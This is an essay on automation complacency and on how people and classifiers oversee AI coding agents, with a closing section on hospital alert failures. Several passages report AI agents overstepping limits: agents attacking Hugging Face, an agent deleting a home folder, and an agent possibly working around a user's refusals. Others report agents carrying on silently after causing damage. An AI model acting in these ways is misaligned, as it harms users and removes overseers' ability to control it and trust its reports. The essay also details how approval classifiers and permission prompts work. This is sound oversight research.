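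*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 participants. Participants detected more automation failures when the automation's reliability varied than when it was constant, and the difference appeared after about 20 minutes. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives the average detection rates as 82% with variable reliability and 33% with constant reliability. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. This is strong evidence against tiredness as the main cause of the missed failures, since tired people should also have missed them when they had nothing else to do.

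The 1992 experiment found no significant difference between the group whose software consistently missed two shifts per block and the group whose software consistently missed seven. Consistency seemed to matter more than the level of reliability. But with 24 people divided among the conditions, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference.

Another experiment in the same report tested whether people notice when automation behaves oddly. The software took full control of one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time and occasionally did it slightly wrong. The target drifted slowly, the response to a gauge came late, or a pump stayed on too long. Afterward, participants reported 50% of the deviations in the target task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in the fuel task. There were only six people per task, they reported from memory, and the researchers discouraged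 them from looking for deviations. Even so, the experiment comes closer than most laboratory work to the situation of a supervisor whose familiar system has begun to act a little differently.

Repeated failures might keep people alert, so Molloy and Parasuraman tested what happens when there is only one. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), some participants did all three flight tasks, some watched only the gauges, and some did a simple vigilance task. The automation failed once in 30 minutes. Among people doing all three tasks or the simple vigilance task, more detected the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. People who watched only the gauges did equally well in both periods. People may therefore monitor more consistently when they give a fairly rich display their full attention than when the display is dull or they have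 other tasks to do.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed and were less aware of what was going on. These losses were most serious when the automation chose or carried out actions rather than only giving people information. Any trim motor, pump or software agent that acts by itself falls into this category.

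### How often an ideal monitor would look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that these experiments had not shown complacency. A person with three tasks can't look everywhere at once, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss some faults. Detection rates alone therefore can't show that a monitor is complacent. Researchers must also work out how often an ideal monitor would look and show that this person looked less often. Moray and Inagaki also warned that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

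In the flight simulation, a shifted pointer stayed visible for ten seconds, so someone who glanced briefly at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch a third of the software's failures, the same share the constant group caught on average. Glancing every ten seconds would catch them all but would take 40 more glances per block. With two failures per block, those extra glances would catch 1.33 more failures, or one for every 30 extra glances, compared with one for every nine if there were seven failures per block.

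Whether 30 glances are worth making depends on how much each one hurts performance on the other tasks and how bad a missed failure is. The participants had little basis for judging this. The experimenters told them to supervise the software and respond to whatever it missed, but also to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated. A participant who followed the second instruction closely would look complacent if judged by the first.

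In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson modeled how people divide their attention between tasks, assigning a penalty to each way of dividing it. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. They applied the model to earlier data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. Complacency should grow as people get used to a reliable system, so they concluded that it did not explain the poor performance. People may have been learning how to share their attention.

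Other experiments made it easier to define how much checking is ideal. In one that Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey published in 2008, 24 participants ran a simulated life-support system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Verifying a diagnosis required opening certain readings, so the researchers could compare these with the readings each participant opened. They found that participants opened too few. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked least, although some who checked little still avoided the mistake.

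This is better evidence of complacency than any detection rate, because the standard doesn't depend on guessing how often people should look. But it doesn't show whether a full check was worth the time when the aid had almost always been right. In later work by Manzey's group, some participants opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong advice, so a record that someone looked at the evidence doesn't prove that they took it in.

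Given Moray and Inagaki's objection, the 1993 experiment shows that constant reliability made people miss more failures while they were busy, but it doesn't show whether those people were careless, badly instructed or sensibly attending to something else.

### Rare faults and the threshold for speaking up

People also miss more faults when faults are rare, even when looking straight at them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a task modelled on airport baggage screening, in which participants searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in 100 did.

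Signal detection theory predicts a change of this kind. A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a fault only if the evidence for it exceeds

(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the prevalence of faults. The evidence is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation would be if there were a fault than if there were none. If both errors cost the same, the limit is 1 when half of the cases are faulty and 99 when one in 100 is.

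The next table compares Wolfe's participants with a hypothetical reviewer who follows this rule and treats both errors as equally bad. The calculation for this reviewer assumes two bell curves with centres three standard deviations apart. This sensitivity matches the participants' 7% at the highest prevalence.

| Prevalence | Required likelihood ratio | Participants' misses | Calculated misses | Calculated false alarms |
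|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 9 | 16% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 30% | 51% | 0.1% |

The participants raised their thresholds less than the rule recommends. A sensible reviewer would miss rare faults if a missed fault mattered no more than a false alarm, so missing them is not necessarily a lapse. In oversight, a missed fault usually matters far more. If it is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the correct threshold at 1% prevalence is the same as at 50% prevalence when both errors are equally bad. The reviewer should then miss only 7% of faults, but would also flag about 7% of sound cases, or about seven for every fault correctly flagged.

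Wolfe's group confirmed in 2007 that the effect is mainly a change of threshold. Misses rose and false alarms fell, while sensitivity stayed about the same. The group tried several ways to persuade participants to adopt a better threshold, but most failed. Searchers at low prevalence also tend to give up sooner on images in which they have found nothing, so reduced checking can occur together with the change of threshold.

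Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected a less worrying cause, that people who say "no" hundreds of times in a row sometimes press the "no" key before they can stop themselves. When they let participants correct their last answer, the effect of prevalence disappeared. Their displays were simple, however, and Wolfe's group found that people still missed rare targets in more realistic baggage images even when they could correct themselves. An "undo" button is easy to add, but it probably won't solve the problem in complex work.

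Tiredness, a higher threshold for reporting a fault, and less checking all lead people to miss faults, so experimenters use other measurements to tell which of them caused a miss.

| Cause | What changes | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decline of vigilance | The person can't keep up the effort of attention | Misses increase during the first half-hour although faults are no rarer |
| Raised threshold | The person wants more evidence before reporting a fault | Misses increase while false alarms decrease |
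| Reduced checking | The person looks at the system less often or less thoroughly | Fewer glances or opened readings, especially when other tasks compete |

### False alarms and trust

Many people who monitor automation have an alarm to help them, and its errors affect how they work. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is feeling free to do something else while it is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and missed faults to reduce only reliance.

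In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley tested how missed faults and false alarms affect people's use of an automated aid. The aid helped 32 students monitor a system while they did a tracking task. Missed faults appeared to reduce only reliance. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than missed faults did. This is probably because people notice every false alarm, since it interrupts them and they find nothing wrong, but may never learn that the aid missed a fault.

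Wickens and Dixon combined results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids. They estimated that an aid is worse than none if it is right less than about 70% of the time. Installing a rough detector may therefore make supervision worse.

Outside the laboratory, the damage from false alarms is less certain. Wickens and colleagues examined almost 500 collision warnings at five US air traffic control centres and reported in 2009 that nearly half were false. Controllers at the centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore the true ones. Controllers could usually see the aircraft on their own screens and often acted before the warning came, so unlike Dixon's students, they could judge the warnings for themselves. This suggests that false alarms do the least harm when the person has an independent view of the situation.

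### Remedies

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried a version of this in the same flight simulation, over three 30-minute sessions. During the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at detecting the automation's failures. One group then took over the gauges for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In a second group, only those who had been monitoring badly did so. Both groups then detected significantly more failures than people who never took over. The improvement lasted for the rest of the experiment, about 40 minutes, but nobody tested whether it would last for a week.

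Brief spells of automation showed little sign of making people worse at manual control. In the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants who resumed a task by hand after ten minutes of automation did about as well as before. However, each spell was far too short for skills to decline in the way that worried Bainbridge.

Letting people see an aid fail is more effective than warning them that it can. In the life-support experiment, one group saw wrong diagnoses during training, while the other was only told they were possible. The first group later checked more thoroughly, but still not completely. The test came soon after the training, so it doesn't establish how quickly the effect fades. A long run of correct diagnoses at work would presumably weaken it.

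The most successful remedy for missed rare targets in Wolfe's 2007 experiments was a short burst of trials in which targets were common and participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Participants then kept a better threshold for reporting a target during longer periods with rare targets and no feedback, but the bursts had to be repeated. Mackworth had also found that detection held up when he told participants about their misses or let them rest for half an hour between half-hour watches.

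Bainbridge objected to artificial faults because operators will stop trusting a computer if managers deliberately make it fail more often. The bursts of frequent targets partly avoid this problem, because participants know that they belong to a training period. Hidden test cases in live work are riskier. Operators need to learn promptly that each one was a test, or they may draw the wrong conclusion about the system. Somebody must also make sure that a test never triggers a real response.

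Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where participants were already looking, but participants still missed the automation's failures. Bainbridge recommended designing automation to fail obviously and to monitor itself for unusual movement in the variables it controls. The statistical methods for charting a controller's corrections provide similar monitoring.

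### Students, short sessions and frequent failures

Most participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers with an hour or two of practice. They had no career at stake, and nobody was hurt when they missed something. Experts might do better because they know which signs matter, or worse because they have had years to learn that the system nearly always works.

Evidence from professionals suggests that expertise doesn't remove the problem. Over several months, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a test where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found poor monitoring of automation in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice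 doesn't overcome it.

A more serious limitation is that automation fails far more often in the laboratory than in much real work. The "highly reliable" software of 1992 failed 12 times an hour, so participants got more practice at catching failures in one afternoon than many real supervisors get in years. The researchers suggested that complacency would also limit performance with automation that is 99% reliable or better, but they did not test this. Molloy and Parasuraman used a single failure, but it came within half an hour, and participants knew they were in an experiment. No two-hour session can reproduce the months of uneventful work that precede many real failures. Researchers were still using the same flight tasks in 2026 to study how trust relates to eye movements.

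Scoring people on how they respond to planned faults also overlooks some of what they contribute. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that specialists treat variation in human performance as a problem to eliminate or control, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. An operator who notices an odd noise or invents a workaround gets no credit in an experiment that counts only key presses. Missed faults still matter, but this is a reason not to treat a laboratory detection rate as a measure of everything a supervisor does.

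These experiments also rarely test whether people notice a change in a system's overall pattern of actions, which matters most when the system acts all the time. For example, a system that normally acts 100 times a day might start acting 110 times, or 60% of its interventions might go upward instead of half. Nearly all the experiments test whether a person notices a particular event, such as a double step, a shifted pointer or a tool in a bag. The closest results are a 1992 finding that participants missed slow drifts and late responses at least half the time, and Wickens and Kessel's finding that people detect changed behaviour sooner when they are steering.

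## People who approve the actions of AI agents

Software developers who use coding agents face much the same task as the people in those experiments, but at work and with their own files. The agent proposes one action after another, nearly all harmless, and the developer has to stop the rare harmful one. Evidence on how well developers do this comes from tests, companies' usage records and developers' own accounts. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and has built software to replace most of developers' approvals.

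### What the agent asks and what the user sees

At each step, a coding agent's language model writes a request to read a file, edit one or run a command. The program around the model checks the request against its rules and then runs it, refuses it or asks the user. The model receives the result and writes its next request. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026 and counted an average of about ten actions per user message, and sometimes more than 100.

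Products differ in which actions they ask users to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents. By default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before changing a file in the user's project folder, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor made the change without asking.

A permission prompt typically shows the command the agent wants to run. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user told Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked to run a line of script that checked whether the file existed, made the change with an editing program called sed, and searched the file for both words. One of the possible answers also approved later edits with sed. A developer who knows the notation can work out what such a line does, but even a short command can have effects that its text doesn't show. The command "cargo build"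 compiles a program and also runs any scripts in the packages the program depends on. If one of those packages is malicious, its script could read the user's login keys, and the prompt would still show only "cargo build".

Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program also allows one that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

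In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers to "auto mode", in which a classifier instead of the user decides whether to approve the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval. For most other actions, a language model makes a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then reconsiders anything it blocked, this time writing out its reasoning. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. If the model blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

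That last rule treats the number of blocked actions as an alarm. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If such mistakes were independent, a run of three would begin about once in 16 million harmless actions, while 20 would accumulate in about 5,000. In practice they will cluster, because an agent may respond to a mistaken block by trying something similar.

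### One dangerous command per session

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

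The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
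| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 5% of what the classifier missed. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier flagged would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the low overall refusal rate, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

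Participants in the test had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake had no consequences for them. The bad command also came among harmless ones, a condition in which people in laboratory studies miss more too. A developer with access to a company's live database has a much better reason to read each prompt. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for careful users, though it may be realistic for people who click through prompts in low-stakes work.

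Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how often either side raised false alarms in this experiment. A reviewer who refused every request would have scored 100%. The 0.4% figure from the employees' sessions suggests that the classifier didn't get its high score by blocking indiscriminately, but those sessions involved a different set of actions.

The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage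 in judging consent because they know what they meant. Anthropic concedes that someone who reviews every action carefully would arguably be worse off with the classifier, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic's other comparison is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm, and Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These tests help to show how well the classifier works, but they involved no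 human reviewers.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also make their decisions once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, including calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

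One group approved or refused every action. In another, a language model screened the actions first. It let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when prompted |
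|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model screened first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Wrote own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked fewer than the screened group, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Some of the rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

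The rules did little because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. Every action that involved private information was excessive, so "never" would have blocked all of them without blocking any appropriate ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Yan could not determine why this group approved more. Writing rules may have made people feel protected already, although participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

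The screened group's results do not fit well with the idea that people read prompts more carefully when they get fewer of them. The model had removed almost half of the prompts and kept every excessive action, but participants refused no more of those actions than people who saw all 18 prompts. Perhaps nobody had time to tire, since the prompts took each person only about two minutes in total.

People in this experiment refused actions far more often than Anthropic's testers did. They read descriptions in plain language instead of commands, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The simulated assistant also spent no real money, and some of the excessive actions were hardly dangerous, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed.

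### Why a 97% approval rate is ambiguous

Usage records cover real work, but they rarely show whether a decision was right. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex. It may well be right, but three very different reviewers could each approve 970 of 1,000 requests:

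| Reviewer | Faulty requests | Faulty ones refused | Sound ones refused | Faulty ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 9 | 21 | 1 |
| Attentive only to coding style | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Clicks at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97 |

The approval rate depends on how often the agent's requests are faulty, how often the reviewer refuses faulty requests, and how often the reviewer refuses sound ones. The rate alone isn't enough to work out all three. A good agent with a careful reviewer can have the same approval rate as a bad agent whose reviewer approves almost everything. Hospitals have a similar problem when they try to interpret how often doctors dismiss alerts.

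Changes in the approval rate are useful only if the reviewer is paying attention. If the careful reviewer's agent got worse until 100 of every 1,000 requests were faulty, her approval rate would fall to about 89%. The approval rate of someone who clicks at random would stay at 97% however many requests were faulty.

The approval rate's rise from 93% to 97% could mean that agents improved, that users became less careful, or that users saw different requests. If users' own rules had filtered out mainly routine commands, the remaining requests should have been more doubtful and the rate should have fallen. That makes the rise slightly more worrying, but Anthropic doesn't separate the possible causes.

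### Does oversight decay or move?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

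Anthropic thinks automatic approval grows because experienced users switch from approving each action to watching the agent's work and stepping in when necessary. The growth could instead mean that people stop supervising an agent once they are used to it.

A rough calculation shows that Anthropic's explanation is possible. Suppose an agent asks for permission three times per turn and users refuse 7% of requests, in line with the 93% approval rate. About 20% of turns with requests would then contain a refusal. If the requests disappeared from another fifth of sessions, refusals would disappear from about 4% of turns. Interruptions rose by about the same amount, so users would be stopping the agent roughly as often as before. But three requests per turn is a guess, and with ten, the extra interruptions would replace less than half of the lost refusals.

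Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions are a selected group, since those who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before.

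Anthropic's figures on plans are better evidence that users shift their attention. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission requests. Plans are easier to understand than commands and take little effort to change before the work begins. They also cover decisions that users tend to make themselves. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans.

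Even so, neither a high rejection rate nor a high approval rate proves how carefully users review plans. Many of the rejected plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted. Reviewing a plan also can't catch a mistake the agent makes later. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection tried to delete a file named "~". In a command, that symbol stands for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted the home folder instead. A plan to remove one unwanted file would have looked sensible.

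Interrupting can stop a mistake of this kind only if the user is watching and the damage takes time. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Without live supervision, detection can take days. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found out only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

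The records are consistent with attention partly declining and partly shifting as users gain experience. Experienced users still pay attention, but they seem to give most of it to the direction of the work and very little to individual commands. This is sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, but it offers little protection against a destructive command in an otherwise good plan.

### Reports of damage and developers' own accounts

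Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 documented confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without showing harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its work.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. A few reports involved both. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the surrounding program's safeguards contributed to 218.

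In 83% of the reports that showed when users noticed the damage, they noticed it immediately. This was often too late, because 40% of the cases with known outcomes involved unrecoverable losses. Users also could not rely on the agent to tell them, because it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known.

People publish accounts of disasters, but not of the many times a refusal prevented one, so these reports can't show how often review works. They also can't establish that automatic approval is riskier. It was a factor in 28% of the reports, but a quarter of Claude Code sessions in 2026 started without prompts, so the share could be about that high even if automatic approval made no difference. The reports are more useful for showing how review fails, and more diligence alone wouldn't solve the problem of the 31 uninformative prompts.

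For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own care in such surveys, and these participants were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online forums.

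Approvers' accounts suggest that how carefully they check depends on the request. About three-quarters said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. In addition, 69.2% interrupted or redirected the agent while it worked, and 52.3% checked the result afterwards. But 40.2% sometimes let it run with little active monitoring. One interviewee said that if he had three hours to deliver something, he would read nothing and only test whether the result worked.

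Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. If someone approves the same kind of command 50 times because of a deadline, a program that learns from those approvals may turn hasty decisions into a permanent rule. Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. He couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or another way to do what he had forbidden.

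Making mistakes reversible can reduce the need for approvals. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them, which gives the user more time to review them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents inspected what their commands had done and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes remained on hold for the user to review. The system still asks before an agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can take back a leaked password.

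### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs out, a program that refers every action to a person could be less safe than one that refers only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. No human reviewers took part. The model assumes that a reviewer who has already handled n requests catches a dangerous one with probability

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

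where C is the number of requests that the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, then loses two percentage points with each further request, and after 65 requests catches only one danger in five.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a language model and a set of fixed rules had scored for risk. With C at 25, the best policy referred 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. With C at 50, the best policy referred 72% and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw every action.

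The general result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges, and the percentages have little meaning outside the simulation. Two-thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. When people miss that much before they are tired, giving them fewer requests has limited benefit. A better reason to send reviewers fewer actions would be that something else, such as a classifier or a reversible file system, handles the rest more reliably.

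### Planted test cases

An organisation can find out how attentive its reviewers are by planting some faulty requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers, and measuring the share that reviewers refuse. Of the three hypothetical reviewers with a 97% approval rate, the careful one would refuse about nine in ten planted requests, the one who looks only at style would refuse almost none, and the one who clicks at random would refuse three in 100.

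A few tests can identify an inattentive reviewer. If passing requires refusing at least three of five planted requests, a reviewer who catches 90% of them will pass 99% of the time, and one who catches 13.6% will pass only 2% of the time. Detecting a decline from 90% to 70% takes about 20 tests. A company could pool test results from many developers and plot the refusal rate against the number of earlier prompts, which would replace Turan's assumed curve with a measured one.

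The test cases should include unusual but sound requests, and the organisation should track how often people refuse them, because otherwise anyone could pass by refusing everything. The faults in the test cases should be beyond dispute, which is difficult to achieve. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, and the pragmatic one judged 87 of them safe, while the cautious one judged only 45 safe.

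Test results apply only to the kind of fault tested. A reviewer who refuses a command to wipe a disk may still approve one that deletes shared copies of a project when the user wanted to tidy up local ones. Basing planted cases on real incidents would make the measurement more realistic. Frequent tests also make faults more common, which probably makes reviewers more willing to refuse, so reviewers may catch a larger share of faults during testing than they would without it.

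The same method could help to settle whether users' oversight weakens with experience or shifts to other forms. Researchers could plant a fault in a plan, or in the middle of a session with automatic approval, and record whether experienced users stop the agent and how long they take. Anthropic's experiment tested only permission prompts, the form of oversight that its experienced users rely on least.

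## What hospital alert records show

Hospitals have logged their software's alerts for years, and researchers have traced some changes in those logs to specific faults. These records are the most direct evidence on whether an intervention rate, which hospitals call an alert's firing rate, can reveal a malfunction. The usage records of coding agents are less informative because they show how often people approve requests, but rarely whether they were right to.

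### How an alert rule fails silently

An alert rule is a small program that compares a patient's record with a list of conditions and shows a message if all of them are true. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that often disturbs the thyroid gland. It suggested a thyroid test if

- the patient was taking amiodarone,
- the patient had been taking it for at least a year, and
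- the record contained no thyroid test from the past year.

The rule checked whether a patient was taking amiodarone by looking for the drug's internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Doctors could still prescribe the drug, but the rule no longer detected patients with new prescriptions. No error message appeared, because the software treated them like the many patients who don't take amiodarone.

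Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, reconstructed what happened next. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so the alert still fired for them. New patients had the new code, but they would not have qualified for an alert until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect during the first year. After that, the firing rate fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients replaced them.

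The hospital discovered the fault by accident in February 2013. One of the researchers was demonstrating the software and chose this alert as an example, but it didn't appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital corrected the rule the next day, about 39 months after the fault began.

### Four faults at one hospital

The discovery prompted the team to plot the firing rates of all 201 active alerts and look for odd patterns. They investigated four faults in all. To estimate the size of each, they fitted a model to the alert's counts on normal days, allowing for long-term growth and quieter weekends, and compared its predictions with the actual counts during the fault.

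| Alert | Cause | Estimated error | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Changed drug code | 9,774 missing | 39 months |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Mistaken edit to the rule | 176,708 missing | 850 days |
| All alerts | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra | A few days |
| Antiplatelet drugs for coronary artery disease | Failure of a separate drug database | 69,592 extra | 19 days |

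Massachusetts requires regular lead tests for young children. The alert for two-year-olds suddenly began firing less often in 2009, then stopped, and started again in 2011. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, on the patient's sex and smoking status, without filling in any values. The software treated an empty condition as false, so the rule could never fire. The researchers suspect that whoever did this meant to edit a different rule.

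The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to work this out. Staff were supposed to log every edit, but the log showed no change to this rule since 2006, and a software bug had made a separate automatic log useless for reconstructing the order of events. The matching alerts for children aged one, three and four had kept firing normally, so a chart comparing all four alerts would have made the fault obvious.

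The system-wide surge began with an upgrade that the hospital considered low-risk. Programmers had tidied up the code that processes reminders and did not expect its behavior to change. The software then produced 1,240,017 alerts, compared with the model's prediction of 380,835. It recommended a mammogram, a Pap smear and cholesterol screening for a healthy two-month-old boy.

The antiplatelet alert recommends drugs such as aspirin to patients with coronary artery disease who aren't taking any. It relied on a separate service to identify which drugs were antiplatelets. After a restart, the service failed to identify any, so the alert also fired for patients who were already taking aspirin. It fired 94,343 times instead of about 24,751. Users complained almost at once, but diagnosing and fixing the fault took most of the 19 days it lasted, so a faster alarm would have saved little time.

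These figures count alerts, not patients, and one patient can trigger the same alert several times in a visit. They also don't show whether anyone was harmed.

### Why missing alerts last longer

Users quickly reported both surges in alerts, but the two faults that suppressed alerts each lasted more than two years. A doctor will notice a missing alert only if they remember that it should have appeared, in which case they have little need for it.

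Four cases from one hospital are too few to establish a general rule, and evidence from another hospital complicates the pattern. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) describes four malfunctions at Oregon Health and Science University that neither users nor analysts had previously identified. Three had suppressed alerts, as one would expect, but the fourth had made an alert about coronary artery disease fire at least twice as often as its normal rate of roughly 200 times a month.

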